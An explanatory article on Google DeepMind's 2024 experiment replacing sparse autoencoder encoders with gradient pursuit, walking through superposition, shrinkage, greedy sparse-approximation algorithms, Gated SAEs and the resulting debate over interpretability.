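# Google DeepMind's 2024 test of inference-time optimisation against sparse autoencoder encoders

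## Sparse autoencoders and the doubt about their encoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that rewrite a language model's internal state as a sum of a few learned features. In April 2024 Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, took trained SAEs and replaced the encoder, which picks the features for each input, with an iterative algorithm. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported "a significant improvement in loss recovered" at equal sparsity, meaning that using the SAEs' reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions less. It did not recommend switching, because nobody had yet studied in detail whether the algorithm's choices of features were as interpretable as the encoder's. Later tests on SAEs with better encoders found much smaller gains. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*,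 Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark (2024) measured a drop of 3 to 5% in the variation that the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

### Features as directions

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by breaking it into parts that a person can understand. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. Individual neurons, which correspond to single entries in the vector, turn out to be poor units to study, although they are the obvious choice. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, describes one neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

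One likely cause is superposition. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as being in Arabic script, and models are hypothesised to store each feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. When several features are present, their directions add up, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Early evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The hypothesis also has a theoretical basis, since most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored as a direction in a single step.

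An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, but they interfered with one another, so one active feature made others look slightly active. Rare features are seldom active together, so this interference does little harm. This is why researchers expect features to be sparse, with only a few active on any one input.

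*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the hypothesis that the activation vector equals Az, where A is a fixed matrix with one column per feature and z is a list of non-negative strengths, nearly all zero. Researchers can observe the activation vector but know neither A nor z, and z has many more entries than the vector they hope to recover it from.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE learns an estimate of A from a large number of activation vectors, together with a quick way of estimating z. The encoder does the second job. For an activation vector x it computes

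f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

where W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, the two b's are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of f are the feature strengths. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the learned feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

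Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths times a coefficient λ, which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active features, but that count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they use the sum of strengths instead. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this design as its baseline and also holds every dictionary direction to length one. Without that constraint, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving all the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions.

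Researchers commonly score the result with two numbers. L0 is the average number of features active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Loss recovered concerns the language model itself. The researcher measures the model's prediction loss three times: with the model untouched, with x̂ in place of x, and with a vector of zeros in place of x ("zero ablation"). Then

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

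Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for an SAE that always outputs zeros. The same Google DeepMind update gives an example using GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and an SAE with 131,072 features and an L0 of about 60. The model's normal loss was 2.88. Splicing in the SAE raised the loss to 3.06, while using zeros instead raised it above 10. The SAE therefore added 0.18 to the loss, compared with more than 7.1 for zeros, so the loss recovered was about 97.5%.

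The 97.5% figure makes the SAE look better than it is. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 0.18 raises the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave it just as uncertain) by about 20%. The team also had a low opinion of this SAE because most of its features were dead, meaning that they never became active. The percentage is high because the SAE was on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions. Zeroing one inner layer of a deep model usually does little harm, so the same 0.18 increase there would give a much lower percentage. Google DeepMind makes this point in a footnote and says the team found no metric it was fully satisfied with. Loss recovered can rank two methods applied at the same place in the same model, but it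 can't show that this SAE is better than Bricken and colleagues' main SAE, which scored 79% on the only multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of a one-layer model.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect. Take an SAE with a single feature whose true strength is 1, and let a be the strength that the encoder gives it. With λ = 1, training minimises

(1 − a)² + a

The correct answer, a = 1, has a loss of 0 + 1 = 1. Setting the derivative, −2(1 − a) + 1, to zero gives a = 1/2, which has a loss of only 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. So the trained SAE gives the feature half its true strength, although a perfect reconstruction would have used the same one feature and been just as sparse.

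This is shrinkage, which Wright and Sharkey (2024) call feature suppression in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. Statisticians know the same effect from the Lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty. For a feature of true strength g, the calculation gives g − λ/2. The penalty subtracts a constant amount, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 comes out at 9.5, one of strength 0.6 comes out at 0.1, and one of strength 0.4 vanishes.

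Wright and Sharkey then looked for the effect in SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. To try to correct this, they froze the encoder, so that each input kept the features it already had, gave every feature an adjustable scaling factor, and retrained without the penalty. Training the scaling factors, with one offset vector also kept fixed, closed about 16% of the gap in perplexity between the normal model and the model with the SAE spliced in. Retraining the dictionary as well brought this to 24%.

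These numbers matter for any test of a replacement encoder because a new method that improves the reconstruction may be choosing better features or may only be undoing shrinkage. A researcher can undo some of the shrinkage without changing which features are chosen. Rajamanoharan and colleagues similarly describe the encoder's output as both detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are. The penalty is necessary for detection but makes the estimates less accurate.

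### Two problems inside one network

On paper the encoder and decoder look like mirror images, one matrix going in and one coming out, and training fits them together. Yet they solve different problems. Google DeepMind's post gives the name sparse coding to learning the dictionary from data, and the name sparse approximation to finding the best reconstruction of one vector from a few entries of a dictionary that is already fixed. (Usage varies. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, speak of dictionary learning and sparse inference, and keep "sparse coding" for the two together.)

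Sparse approximation means finding the coefficients a that minimise ‖Da − x‖, where D is the dictionary and at most k entries of a may be nonzero. Once the k features are known, ordinary least squares gives their coefficients. Choosing the features is what makes the exact problem NP-hard, and in the worst case it requires searching every possible set. For the GPT-2 XL dictionary, with 60 features chosen from 131,072, there are about 10²²⁵ sets. Practical methods therefore look for a good approximation. Smith used gradient pursuit, which builds the set greedily.

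An SAE's encoder has to solve the same problem with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off at zero. O'Neill and colleagues call this amortised inference, because the optimisation happens once, during training, and the same fast formula is then applied to every input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also treats an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding that can miss better sparse codes.

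A small example shows how a formula of this kind can fail. Suppose the dictionary holds two directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the input is the first alone. An encoder that scores each feature by the overlap between its direction and the input gives the first feature 1 and the second 0.6, although the second is absent. An offset of −0.6 removes the false score, but it also lowers every true score for that feature by 0.6, so the encoder misses the second feature when it is present alone at strength 0.5.

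With two features, the encoder can avoid interference by using scoring directions that differ from the dictionary's own. For example, scoring the second feature with (0, 1.25) gives exactly 0 on the first direction and exactly 1 on the second. With more features than dimensions, no choice of scoring directions can do this for all features at once, so some interference remains. O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that, under standard conditions and with two or more features active at a time, an encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot return the best code for every input. Their theorem does not establish how large the shortfall is in a real model.

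An SAE can score poorly because its dictionary lacks the right directions or because its encoder selects poorly among good ones. Google DeepMind, in the short summary that accompanied the full update, described the encoder as "a weak function with a range of issues". Inference-time optimisation (ITO), the team's name for keeping a trained dictionary and solving for each input's coefficients afresh, separates the two causes. It also lets researchers compare two dictionaries using the same solver, which was the main reason for the April 2024 test.

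### Anthropic's case for a weak encoder

Better algorithms for sparse approximation existed long before SAEs. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on the SAE, which they call a weak dictionary-learning algorithm. They chose it because it can easily be trained on billions of vectors, and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", able to recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

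The argument is that SAEs are meant to find the features the model uses, and sparse reconstruction is only a means to that end. The model's later layers must extract those features from the activation vector using the computations available to them. Exact recovery of sparse features is NP-hard, so the model is certainly not doing that. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, with a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so it should have about the same power to extract features from superposition. If the encoder cannot find a feature, perhaps the next layer cannot either, in which case the encoder's weakness filters out features the model does not use.

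The argument from NP-hardness is less convincing than the one from the resemblance to an MLP layer. NP-hardness rules out fast exact solutions in the worst case, but the algorithms people actually run, including greedy ones, are approximate and fast, so hardness alone does not show that a network couldn't implement them. The argument from resemblance has since gained some theoretical support. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often conflate, that features add up linearly in the activations and that a linear readout can recover them. For a layer that can store m possible features, with at most k active at once, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any algorithm may recover the features, but a linear readout needs a number that grows roughly with k². Doubling the number of simultaneous features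 therefore about doubles the dimensions needed in the first case and about quadruples them in the second. Adding an offset and an activation function to the linear readout, which makes it resemble an SAE encoder or a neuron, barely changes the result.

So activations can, in principle, contain features that an iterative algorithm recovers and a single layer does not, as Anthropic feared. The proof does not show whether this happens in trained language models, which is an empirical question. In 2024 there was little evidence either way. Replying to a comment under the post, a member of the Google DeepMind team found the theoretical argument fairly reasonable but had seen no empirical evidence for or against it, and pointed out that stronger methods do much better on almost every other sparse problem.

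Google DeepMind nonetheless took Anthropic's objection seriously when designing the experiment. Smith replaced only the encoder, instead of replacing the whole SAE and learning a new dictionary with a classical algorithm. This seemed much less open to the objection, because the directions would still come from training with a weak encoder. But it only limits which features are in the dictionary, not which ones the solver uses on a particular input. Even with a sound dictionary, a strong solver can still activate a feature because it improves the reconstruction, in a sentence where the model doesn't use that feature.

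## How gradient pursuit replaces the encoder

With the encoder gone, a sparse approximation algorithm has to find the feature strengths a for each activation vector x. Writing d₁, d₂ and so on for the columns of the dictionary D, it tries to minimise

‖x − Da‖²

with at most k nonzero entries in a and no negative ones. (If the SAE's decoder adds an offset, one subtracts it from x first.) The classical version of the problem allows coefficients of either sign. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add the second condition because a ReLU encoder can only return zero or positive strengths, so a solver that could also subtract features would have an easier task than the encoder it replaces.

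The researcher chooses k, the number of steps gradient pursuit takes. In Google DeepMind's pseudocode, each step adds one feature and k is the same for every token, whereas an encoder with an average L0 of 40 may use 20 features on one token and 60 on another. Gradient pursuit is therefore at a disadvantage when the two are compared at equal L0, because it can't use fewer features on simple tokens and more on complicated ones.

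### Why nobody solves it exactly

The exact problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019) showed in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* that the problem is still NP-hard when the coefficients can't be negative. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, which is deciding whether you can choose triplets from a given list so that each of m objects is in exactly one chosen triplet.

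The puzzle becomes a sparse approximation problem if x is a vector of m ones, k is m/3, and the dictionary has one direction per triplet, with ones at the triplet's three objects and zeros elsewhere. The k chosen directions have only m ones in total, so they can cover all m entries of x only if they never overlap. The error can therefore reach zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Every coefficient in that solution equals 1, so ruling out negative coefficients doesn't make the problem easier.

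The problem may be easier for a real SAE dictionary than in this worst case. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues were working with dictionaries of hundreds of thousands of features, so they judged that guaranteed solutions were probably infeasible and used a greedy algorithm instead.

### Matching pursuit

Greedy algorithms pick one feature at a time. The simplest, matching pursuit, keeps track of a residual r, the part of x that it has not yet explained, which at the start is all of x. With every direction scaled to length one, each step goes as follows:

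1. Compute the inner product of every direction with r.
2. Pick the feature j whose inner product is largest in absolute value.
3. Add dⱼ·r to the coefficient aⱼ, and subtract (dⱼ·r)dⱼ from r.

Each step lowers the squared error by (dⱼ·r)², which is the most that any single feature could achieve.

The third step of Google DeepMind's pseudocode for matching pursuit takes absolute values to find the largest inner product, but then wrongly uses the absolute value as the coefficient, which loses the sign. If the inner product dⱼ·r is −0.5, the correct rule adds −0.5 to the coefficient and lowers the squared error by 0.25, while the pseudocode uses +0.5 and raises the squared error by 0.75. The pseudocode also overwrites the old coefficient instead of adding to it, which gives the wrong result if the algorithm picks the same feature twice. Neither error occurs in the pseudocode for gradient pursuit,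 the algorithm the team used.

Matching pursuit has a weakness of its own, which shows up with the two directions from the encoder example, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Let

x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8)

The inner products of x with d₁ and d₂ are 2.6 and 2.2. Interference makes both higher than the strengths that reconstruct x exactly, which are 2 and 1. Matching pursuit first selects d₁ at strength 2.6, leaving a residual of (0, 0.8). It then adds d₂ at strength 0.64, the inner product of d₂ with this residual. The resulting reconstruction misses x by a distance of 0.48, because the strength of d₁ includes the part of d₂'s contribution that points along d₁ and the second step doesn't correct it.

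### From exact refitting to a single gradient step

Orthogonal matching pursuit repairs this by refitting all the chosen coefficients after each new choice, using least squares. In the example, the refit solves

a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 2.6
0.6a₁ + a₂ = 2.2

and returns 2 and 1. The residual is then at right angles to every chosen feature, whereas matching pursuit only guarantees this for the latest one.

The drawback is that most implementations solve the least squares problem by factorising a matrix. Efficient implementations exist for ordinary processors, but the team wanted to use accelerators (GPUs or TPUs, Google's own chips). These are very fast at multiplying matrices but poor at factorising them, because factorisation is sequential and uses memory in an awkward pattern. Running the solver on an ordinary processor would also mean copying activations off the accelerator and back again, because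 measuring loss recovered involves splicing the reconstruction into the language model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that running on TPUs was possibly not crucial, but it let them reuse their evaluation code with minimal changes.

Gradient pursuit needs only matrix multiplications. *In Greedy Pursuit of New Directions*, by Blumensath and Davies, proposed it as an approximation to orthogonal matching pursuit that takes less computation, and Google DeepMind cites their fuller journal paper, *Gradient Pursuits* (2008). It chooses features in the same way but replaces the exact refit with one step of gradient descent. The gradient of ‖x − Da‖² with respect to a is −2Dᵀr, so the error falls fastest when the coefficients move in proportion to Dᵀr. The algorithm has already computed this vector of inner products to choose a feature. Gradient pursuit keeps the entries for the chosen features,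 sets the rest to zero, and uses the result as its update direction v.

It remains to decide how far to move. Adding s times v to the coefficients adds s times c to the reconstruction, where c = Dv. The squared error becomes

‖r − sc‖² = r·r − 2s(c·r) + s²(c·c)

The derivative with respect to s is −2(c·r) + 2s(c·c), which is zero at

s = (c·r)/(c·c)

This is the best step size for that direction, and it costs one more multiplication by the dictionary, to compute c.

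Gradient pursuit gives the same strengths as matching pursuit for the first two features, 2.6 and 0.64, because after the first step the residual is at right angles to d₁ and the gradient for d₁'s strength is zero. The two algorithms first differ at the third feature. Suppose x also contains a feature of strength 0.5 at right angles to the other two. Matching pursuit adds it at 0.5, leaving an error of 0.48. Gradient pursuit also adds it at 0.5, but in the same step lowers the strength of d₁ from 2.6 to 2.216, reducing the error to 0.288. Orthogonal matching pursuit recovers all three strengths exactly.

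Further gradient steps on the same features would close the gap. In the original two-feature example, the strengths become 2.216 and 0.64, then 2.216 and 0.870, then 2.078 and 0.870, moving towards 2 and 1. Blumensath and Davies mention that one could take several gradient steps per chosen feature, which requires more computation, but Google DeepMind's pseudocode uses one.

How much one step achieves depends on how far the chosen features overlap. Blumensath and Davies (2009), in *Stagewise Weak Gradient Pursuits*, give a worst-case bound on the excess squared error, meaning the error beyond what an exact refit would leave. One gradient step leaves at most a fraction

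((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))²

of it, where κ is the condition number of the matrix of inner products between the chosen features. For two features, this fraction works out as the square of their inner product. It is 0.36 for d₁ and d₂, and the squared error in the two-feature example does shrink by exactly this factor with each further step. If the inner product were 0.1, a single step would remove at least 99% of the excess.

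Blumensath and Davies tested gradient pursuit on 1,000 random dictionaries, each with 256 directions in 128 dimensions. It beat matching pursuit and came close to orthogonal matching pursuit over a wide range of sparsity levels. SAE dictionaries have many more directions per dimension. The one for GPT-2 XL has 131,072 directions in 1,600 dimensions, or about 80 per dimension instead of two, so the random test is only a rough guide to how closely gradient pursuit approximates an exact refit on SAE dictionaries.

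### Keeping the strengths positive

Standard gradient pursuit can return negative coefficients, so Google DeepMind made two changes to prevent this. First, the algorithm chooses the feature with the largest positive inner product, rather than the largest absolute value. A feature with an inner product of −3 could reduce the error a great deal, but only with a negative coefficient. Second, the algorithm sets any negative coefficients to zero after each gradient step, because a step can push the coefficient of an already chosen feature below zero.

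The step size formula doesn't account for this clipping, so a step that triggers it is no longer exactly the best one in its direction. Clipping also lets the algorithm drop features to a limited extent, because the pseudocode treats any feature with zero strength as not chosen. k steps sometimes produce fewer than k active features, either because clipping drops a feature or because the algorithm picks the same one twice. Google DeepMind says repeated picks rarely cause this in practice. Blumensath and Davies advise allowing repeated picks, because the approximate refit leaves some error along features the algorithm has already chosen.

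### What it costs

Gradient pursuit searches the whole dictionary each time it adds a feature, so choosing k features takes about k passes, compared with the encoder's one. Blumensath and Davies count two multiplications by the dictionary per step, one for the inner products and one for c. Google DeepMind's pseudocode has a third because it recomputes the residual from scratch each time. With k = 60, that makes 180 multiplications, compared with the encoder's one. The steps must run in sequence because each depends on the residual from the previous one.

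At most k entries of v and a are nonzero, so a program that stored only those entries could skip most of the arithmetic in two of the three multiplications. The team didn't do this, because the vectors fit in memory and accelerators usually work much better with dense matrices.

Choosing several features per step also saves time. In their 2009 paper, Blumensath and Davies accept every feature whose inner product is at least a fraction α of the largest. They reconstructed a standard test image for magnetic resonance imaging from partial data, using at least 4,000 coefficients. Setting α to 0.5 cut the number of steps from 4,087 to 51 and the time from 1,562 seconds to 19. However, in their tests on random dictionaries, a lower α recovered the correct set of features less often. O'Neill and colleagues also report substantial gains over the encoder from more sophisticated methods that need little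 extra compute.

The compute needed for gradient pursuit is manageable in an evaluation, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested their SAEs on only a little over a million tokens. It would matter far more to someone running gradient pursuit on billions of tokens, for instance while training a dictionary.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider it acceptable in practice to treat gradient pursuit as an upper bound on how well an encoder could do with the same dictionary. The bound isn't strict, because a greedy algorithm can start with a bad choice. For example, if the dictionary's directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and x = (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two, then their inner products with x are 1, 1 and 4/3. Gradient pursuit therefore starts with the third feature, which is absent, and with k = 2 its final error is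 about 0.46. An encoder that scores the features with (1, 0, −2), (0, 1, −2) and (0, 0, 3) returns the correct strengths of 1, 1 and 0 in one pass. SAE dictionaries have too many features for an encoder to do this on every input, but it could still beat gradient pursuit on some.

In that case the large error at least gives a warning. Now go back to x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8) and add a third direction, d₃ = (0, 1), to the dictionary. The algorithm starts with d₁ as before, leaving a residual of (0, 0.8). The inner product of this residual with d₂ is 0.64, but with d₃ it is 0.8, so the algorithm picks d₃ and stops with

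x = 2.6d₁ + 0.8d₃

The reconstruction is perfect and uses two features, as it should, but one of them is wrong and the other has the wrong strength. Orthogonal matching pursuit would give the same result, since with no error left there is nothing to refit. Even an exhaustive search could not distinguish this answer from the correct one, because both have two positive coefficients and zero error. So a perfect reconstruction does not show that the solver found the right features.

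Exact ties like this one are easy to construct when there are as many active features as dimensions, but they are much rarer in sparser problems. With a random dictionary and no noise, if the number of active features is less than half the number of dimensions, then almost surely no other set of that size or smaller fits exactly. This guarantee is weaker for SAEs, because their reconstructions are only approximate and their dictionaries are not random. In the same update, Google DeepMind found that the GPT-2 XL SAE represented the token "weddings" with two features for the word, along with others for plurals and for the ending "dings". When a dictionary holds several directions for nearly the same thing, different sets of features can fit an activation almost equally well, and the solver picks whichever gives the smaller error at each step.

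## What the team found in April 2024 and how it judged the results

Neel Nanda posted the team's update, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, on the AI Alignment Forum on 19 April 2024. Smith's experiment was one of several short write-ups in it that did not meet the team's bar for a paper. In the summary, the team asked readers to treat these write-ups like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and expected some to be wrong. Smith presented the main results as plots and described the gain in loss recovered only as significant, without giving a figure.

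### The experiment

Smith started with SAEs trained with different L1 penalties on the neuron activations of a one-layer language model, the same kind of activations that Bricken and colleagues had studied. A stronger penalty gives a lower L0, so the SAEs had different L0s. Smith then replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, running it on each dictionary at a range of target L0s and measuring loss recovered each time. This gives a curve of loss recovered against L0 for each dictionary, whereas an SAE with its original encoder gives only one point because training fixes its L0.

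For comparison, Smith plotted the original SAEs and also ran gradient pursuit on a random dictionary of the same size, which checks whether a strong solver could fit anything given enough directions to choose from. The random dictionary performed very poorly. By a rough calculation, the best aligned of 131,072 random directions typically accounts for about 1% of a 2,000-dimensional vector's squared length, so 20 steps would explain less than a fifth of it. A good reconstruction from 20 features therefore has to come mostly from what the SAE learned.

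With the trained dictionaries, ITO generally improved significantly on the encoders at equal L0. Smith expected this, since gradient pursuit is a more powerful algorithm than a linear encoder. But each point on the encoders' curve in the plot comes from a different dictionary. At an L0 of 20, for example, a reader might compare an SAE trained to reach 20 with gradient pursuit on a dictionary trained at 99, and the difference would come partly from the solver and partly from the dictionary. Measuring the encoder's shortcomings alone requires keeping the dictionary fixed and running gradient pursuit at the same L0 as that dictionary's own encoder.

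Google DeepMind reported similar results at other sites and in larger models, but without figures.

### Better dictionaries from weaker penalties

The dictionary from the SAE with an L0 of 99 gave the best curve, beating the dictionaries of sparser SAEs even when gradient pursuit could use only a few features. This is surprising because an SAE trained to describe each activation with 20 features might be expected to learn the directions best suited to 20-feature descriptions. Smith called the result striking and suggested that researchers should perhaps train SAEs at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability, then reduce the number of active features.

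As a check, Smith tried the simplest way to reduce the number of active features, which is to keep the encoder and set all but its k largest activations to zero. An SAE trained at an L0 of roughly 100 and cut to 20 features had better loss recovered than an SAE trained at an L0 of 20, so this advantage doesn't depend on gradient pursuit.

Shrinkage complicates this check because the SAE trained at 100 had a weaker penalty, so its top 20 features probably had more accurate strengths for that reason alone. It could have scored better without having a better dictionary. Shrinkage can't explain the gradient pursuit curves, though, because gradient pursuit fits its own strengths instead of using the encoder's. The two tests together are more convincing than either one alone.

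### Strong activations agree and weak ones don't

Smith also inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in how interpretable the two methods' activations were. But the methods typically selected different features and assigned them different strengths, especially where the activations were weak.

The evidence for this is a scatter plot of one feature in one SAE. Smith picked the feature arbitrarily, after checking that it was interpretable. The SAE had an L0 of around 40, so Smith gave gradient pursuit the same target. The strengths given by the encoder and gradient pursuit were highly correlated where the feature was strongly present, but barely correlated where it was weak. The team did not know why. Weak activations may be mostly noise, in which case there is no reason to expect the two methods' results to match, or the methods may detect weak but real features differently.

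Weak activations also make the comparison at equal L0 less fair. An encoder often activates many features so weakly that they hardly affect the reconstruction, but each one adds one to L0. Gradient pursuit rarely does this, because it only adds a feature that accounts for a good part of the remaining error, and its smallest nonzero activation is often far larger. If an encoder activates 40 features on a typical token and 15 of them are negligible, removing those 15 would lower its L0 to 25 with almost no change in loss recovered. The fair comparison would then be with gradient pursuit using 25 features instead of 40.

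Google DeepMind acknowledged this possible bias, which would inflate the gain from ITO. But using the same k on every token puts gradient pursuit at a disadvantage. The update doesn't measure either effect, so the gain at a fair L0 could be smaller or larger than the plot suggests.

### How the team judged the method

The team was most positive about ITO as a way to compare dictionaries. Some applications need only the feature directions, so a score that mixes the quality of the dictionary with the quality of the encoder is not very helpful for them. Elsewhere in the update, for example, Conmy and Nanda made GPT-2 XL write angrier text by adding a single feature's direction to its activations, a technique called activation steering.

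Smith thought replacing the encoder in ordinary use was a potentially valuable direction, but did not think the team could justify recommending it without a more detailed study of interpretability. This caution was sensible, because if one feature in ten had become harder to interpret, someone who inspected five features would still have a 59% chance of picking none of the affected ones.

Smith also raised the possibility of using an algorithm like gradient pursuit during training to learn the dictionary itself. The team had not tried this, partly because its only good way to compare two SAEs was slow manual analysis. It hoped automated methods, such as asking a language model to explain features, would make such experiments easier to judge.

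### The objection in the comments

In a comment under the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks guessed that ITO was mostly relearning the encoder, with some "extra uninterpretable hacks for low activation levels" that happened to improve the reconstruction. If so, gradient pursuit would be no better than the encoder at recognising interpretable features.

Marks also proposed testing the guess by rounding every strength below a small threshold (perhaps 3, judging by the scatter plot) down to zero for both methods. If the guess was right, ITO would no longer beat the encoder.

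A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that Marks would probably lose that bet, and described two comparisons that the post had left out:

- The team let the encoder choose the features, by taking its k strongest, and then optimised their strengths for each input. Gradient pursuit still did better.
- The team kept the encoder and learned a rescaling to correct for shrinkage. Gradient pursuit beat this too.

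The first comparison is more informative. Both methods fit strengths afresh to each input, so the remaining difference must come mainly from which features they use. The comparison also avoids much of the problem of tiny activations, because taking the k strongest features removes them before L0 is counted. So gradient pursuit did more than select the same features as the encoder and correct their strengths. However, the reply gave no figures, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing different features.

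According to the reply, the rounding in Marks's threshold test would change little for gradient pursuit, which tends to give any feature it selects quite a high strength. That seems right, but rounding would also remove the encoder's tiny strengths. This would lower the encoder's L0 with little effect on reconstruction, which would narrow the gap at equal L0. A narrower gap would therefore not prove that gradient pursuit had been exploiting weak activations.

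According to the reply, the same suspicion applies to ordinary SAEs. A linear encoder has trouble avoiding small false activations caused by interference, so an ordinary SAE's weak activations may also be neither interesting nor interpretable.

It also mentioned that gradient pursuit, oddly, almost always adds features that are close to orthogonal to those already chosen. The residual has little left in the directions already used, so a true feature that overlaps with a chosen one gets a low score, as d₂ did in the earlier example. If a model stores related concepts in similar directions, gradient pursuit could systematically favour the wrong features.

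The team's comparisons therefore do not fully answer Marks's objection. They show that gradient pursuit chooses features that reconstruct the activation better, but the reply conceded that it was difficult to say whether those features are also better for interpretability. The team had not run a systematic double-blind comparison because of the time it would take.

### Gated SAEs and a smaller gap

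Five days after the update, on 24 April 2024, the team released its paper on Gated SAEs. Smith contributed an appendix that repeats the ITO analysis with this new design, which has a better encoder.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the encoder's two jobs, detecting features and estimating their strengths, to separate parts:

f = 1[W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag)

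The first factor, the gate, is 1 for each feature whose score is above zero and 0 for the rest. The second factor estimates each feature's strength, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To save parameters, each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate times a learned positive number. This makes the Gated encoder equivalent to an ordinary one-layer encoder with a different activation function, JumpReLU, which outputs zero for inputs up to a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged.

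The two-direction example from the first section shows how gating makes feature strengths more accurate. With a standard encoder, the offset of −0.6 reduces the second feature's strength from 1 to 0.4 when it is present alone. A Gated encoder can apply the offset only to the gate and return the full strength of 1. It still has some difficulty detecting weak features, and misses this one at a strength of 0.5 because the gate's score is then −0.1.

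Training the gate takes some care. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the reconstruction error can't train the gate directly, and the L1 penalty on its own would teach the gate to switch everything off. Writing π for the gate's scores, the training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The last term requires the gate's scores to produce a reasonable reconstruction by themselves. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that these scores, which the penalty shrinks, don't influence the dictionary. When the team let this term update the dictionary too, performance fell. That suggests the L1 penalty can damage the dictionary as well as the strengths, which may partly explain why weaker penalties gave better dictionaries in the April update.

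Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a number γ. Dividing the reconstructions by γ brings them as close as possible to the original activations, so γ is 1 when there is no shrinkage and lower when there is some. They trained both kinds of SAE on several models, including Google's Gemma-7B, whose normal loss in their tests was 2.54. The following SAEs are from the residual stream at layer 20:

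| | Standard SAE | Gated SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 196,608 | 131,072 |
| L0 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| γ | 0.773 | 1.003 |
| Model's loss with the SAE | 3.93 | 3.11 |
| Loss recovered | 91.9% | 96.7% |

The team gave the standard SAE a larger dictionary to match total training compute, because a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute per feature to train.

Removing shrinkage accounts for only a small part of this kind of improvement. The team tested this on a one-layer model by freezing a standard SAE and learning a new scale and offset for each feature's strength. This fixed the shrinkage, but the SAE still performed much worse than the Gated SAEs. The repaired SAE kept its original encoder and decoder directions, so the rest of the Gated SAEs' advantage probably came from learning better directions.

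In the ITO appendix, the gap between the SAEs and gradient pursuit was much smaller for Gated SAEs than for standard ones. Correcting shrinkage in the standard SAEs did not fully explain this difference either. Gradient pursuit performed almost equally well on the best dictionaries of both kinds, so the gap narrowed because the Gated SAEs' own encoders came closer to matching it. A large part of the gain in the April update therefore reflected the weaknesses of standard SAEs, and ITO should not be expected to improve better SAEs as much. The small gain that Engels and colleagues later measured fits this pattern.

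The paper also includes the kind of interpretability study that ITO lacked. Raters looked at 342 features without knowing which kind of SAE each came from, and judged whether each was interpretable, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, so they were at least comparable. The raters concentrated on the inputs that activated each feature most strongly, where the encoder and gradient pursuit largely agreed in Smith's scatter plot, so a useful version of this study for ITO would have to include weak activations.

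### A second look at the high-L0 result

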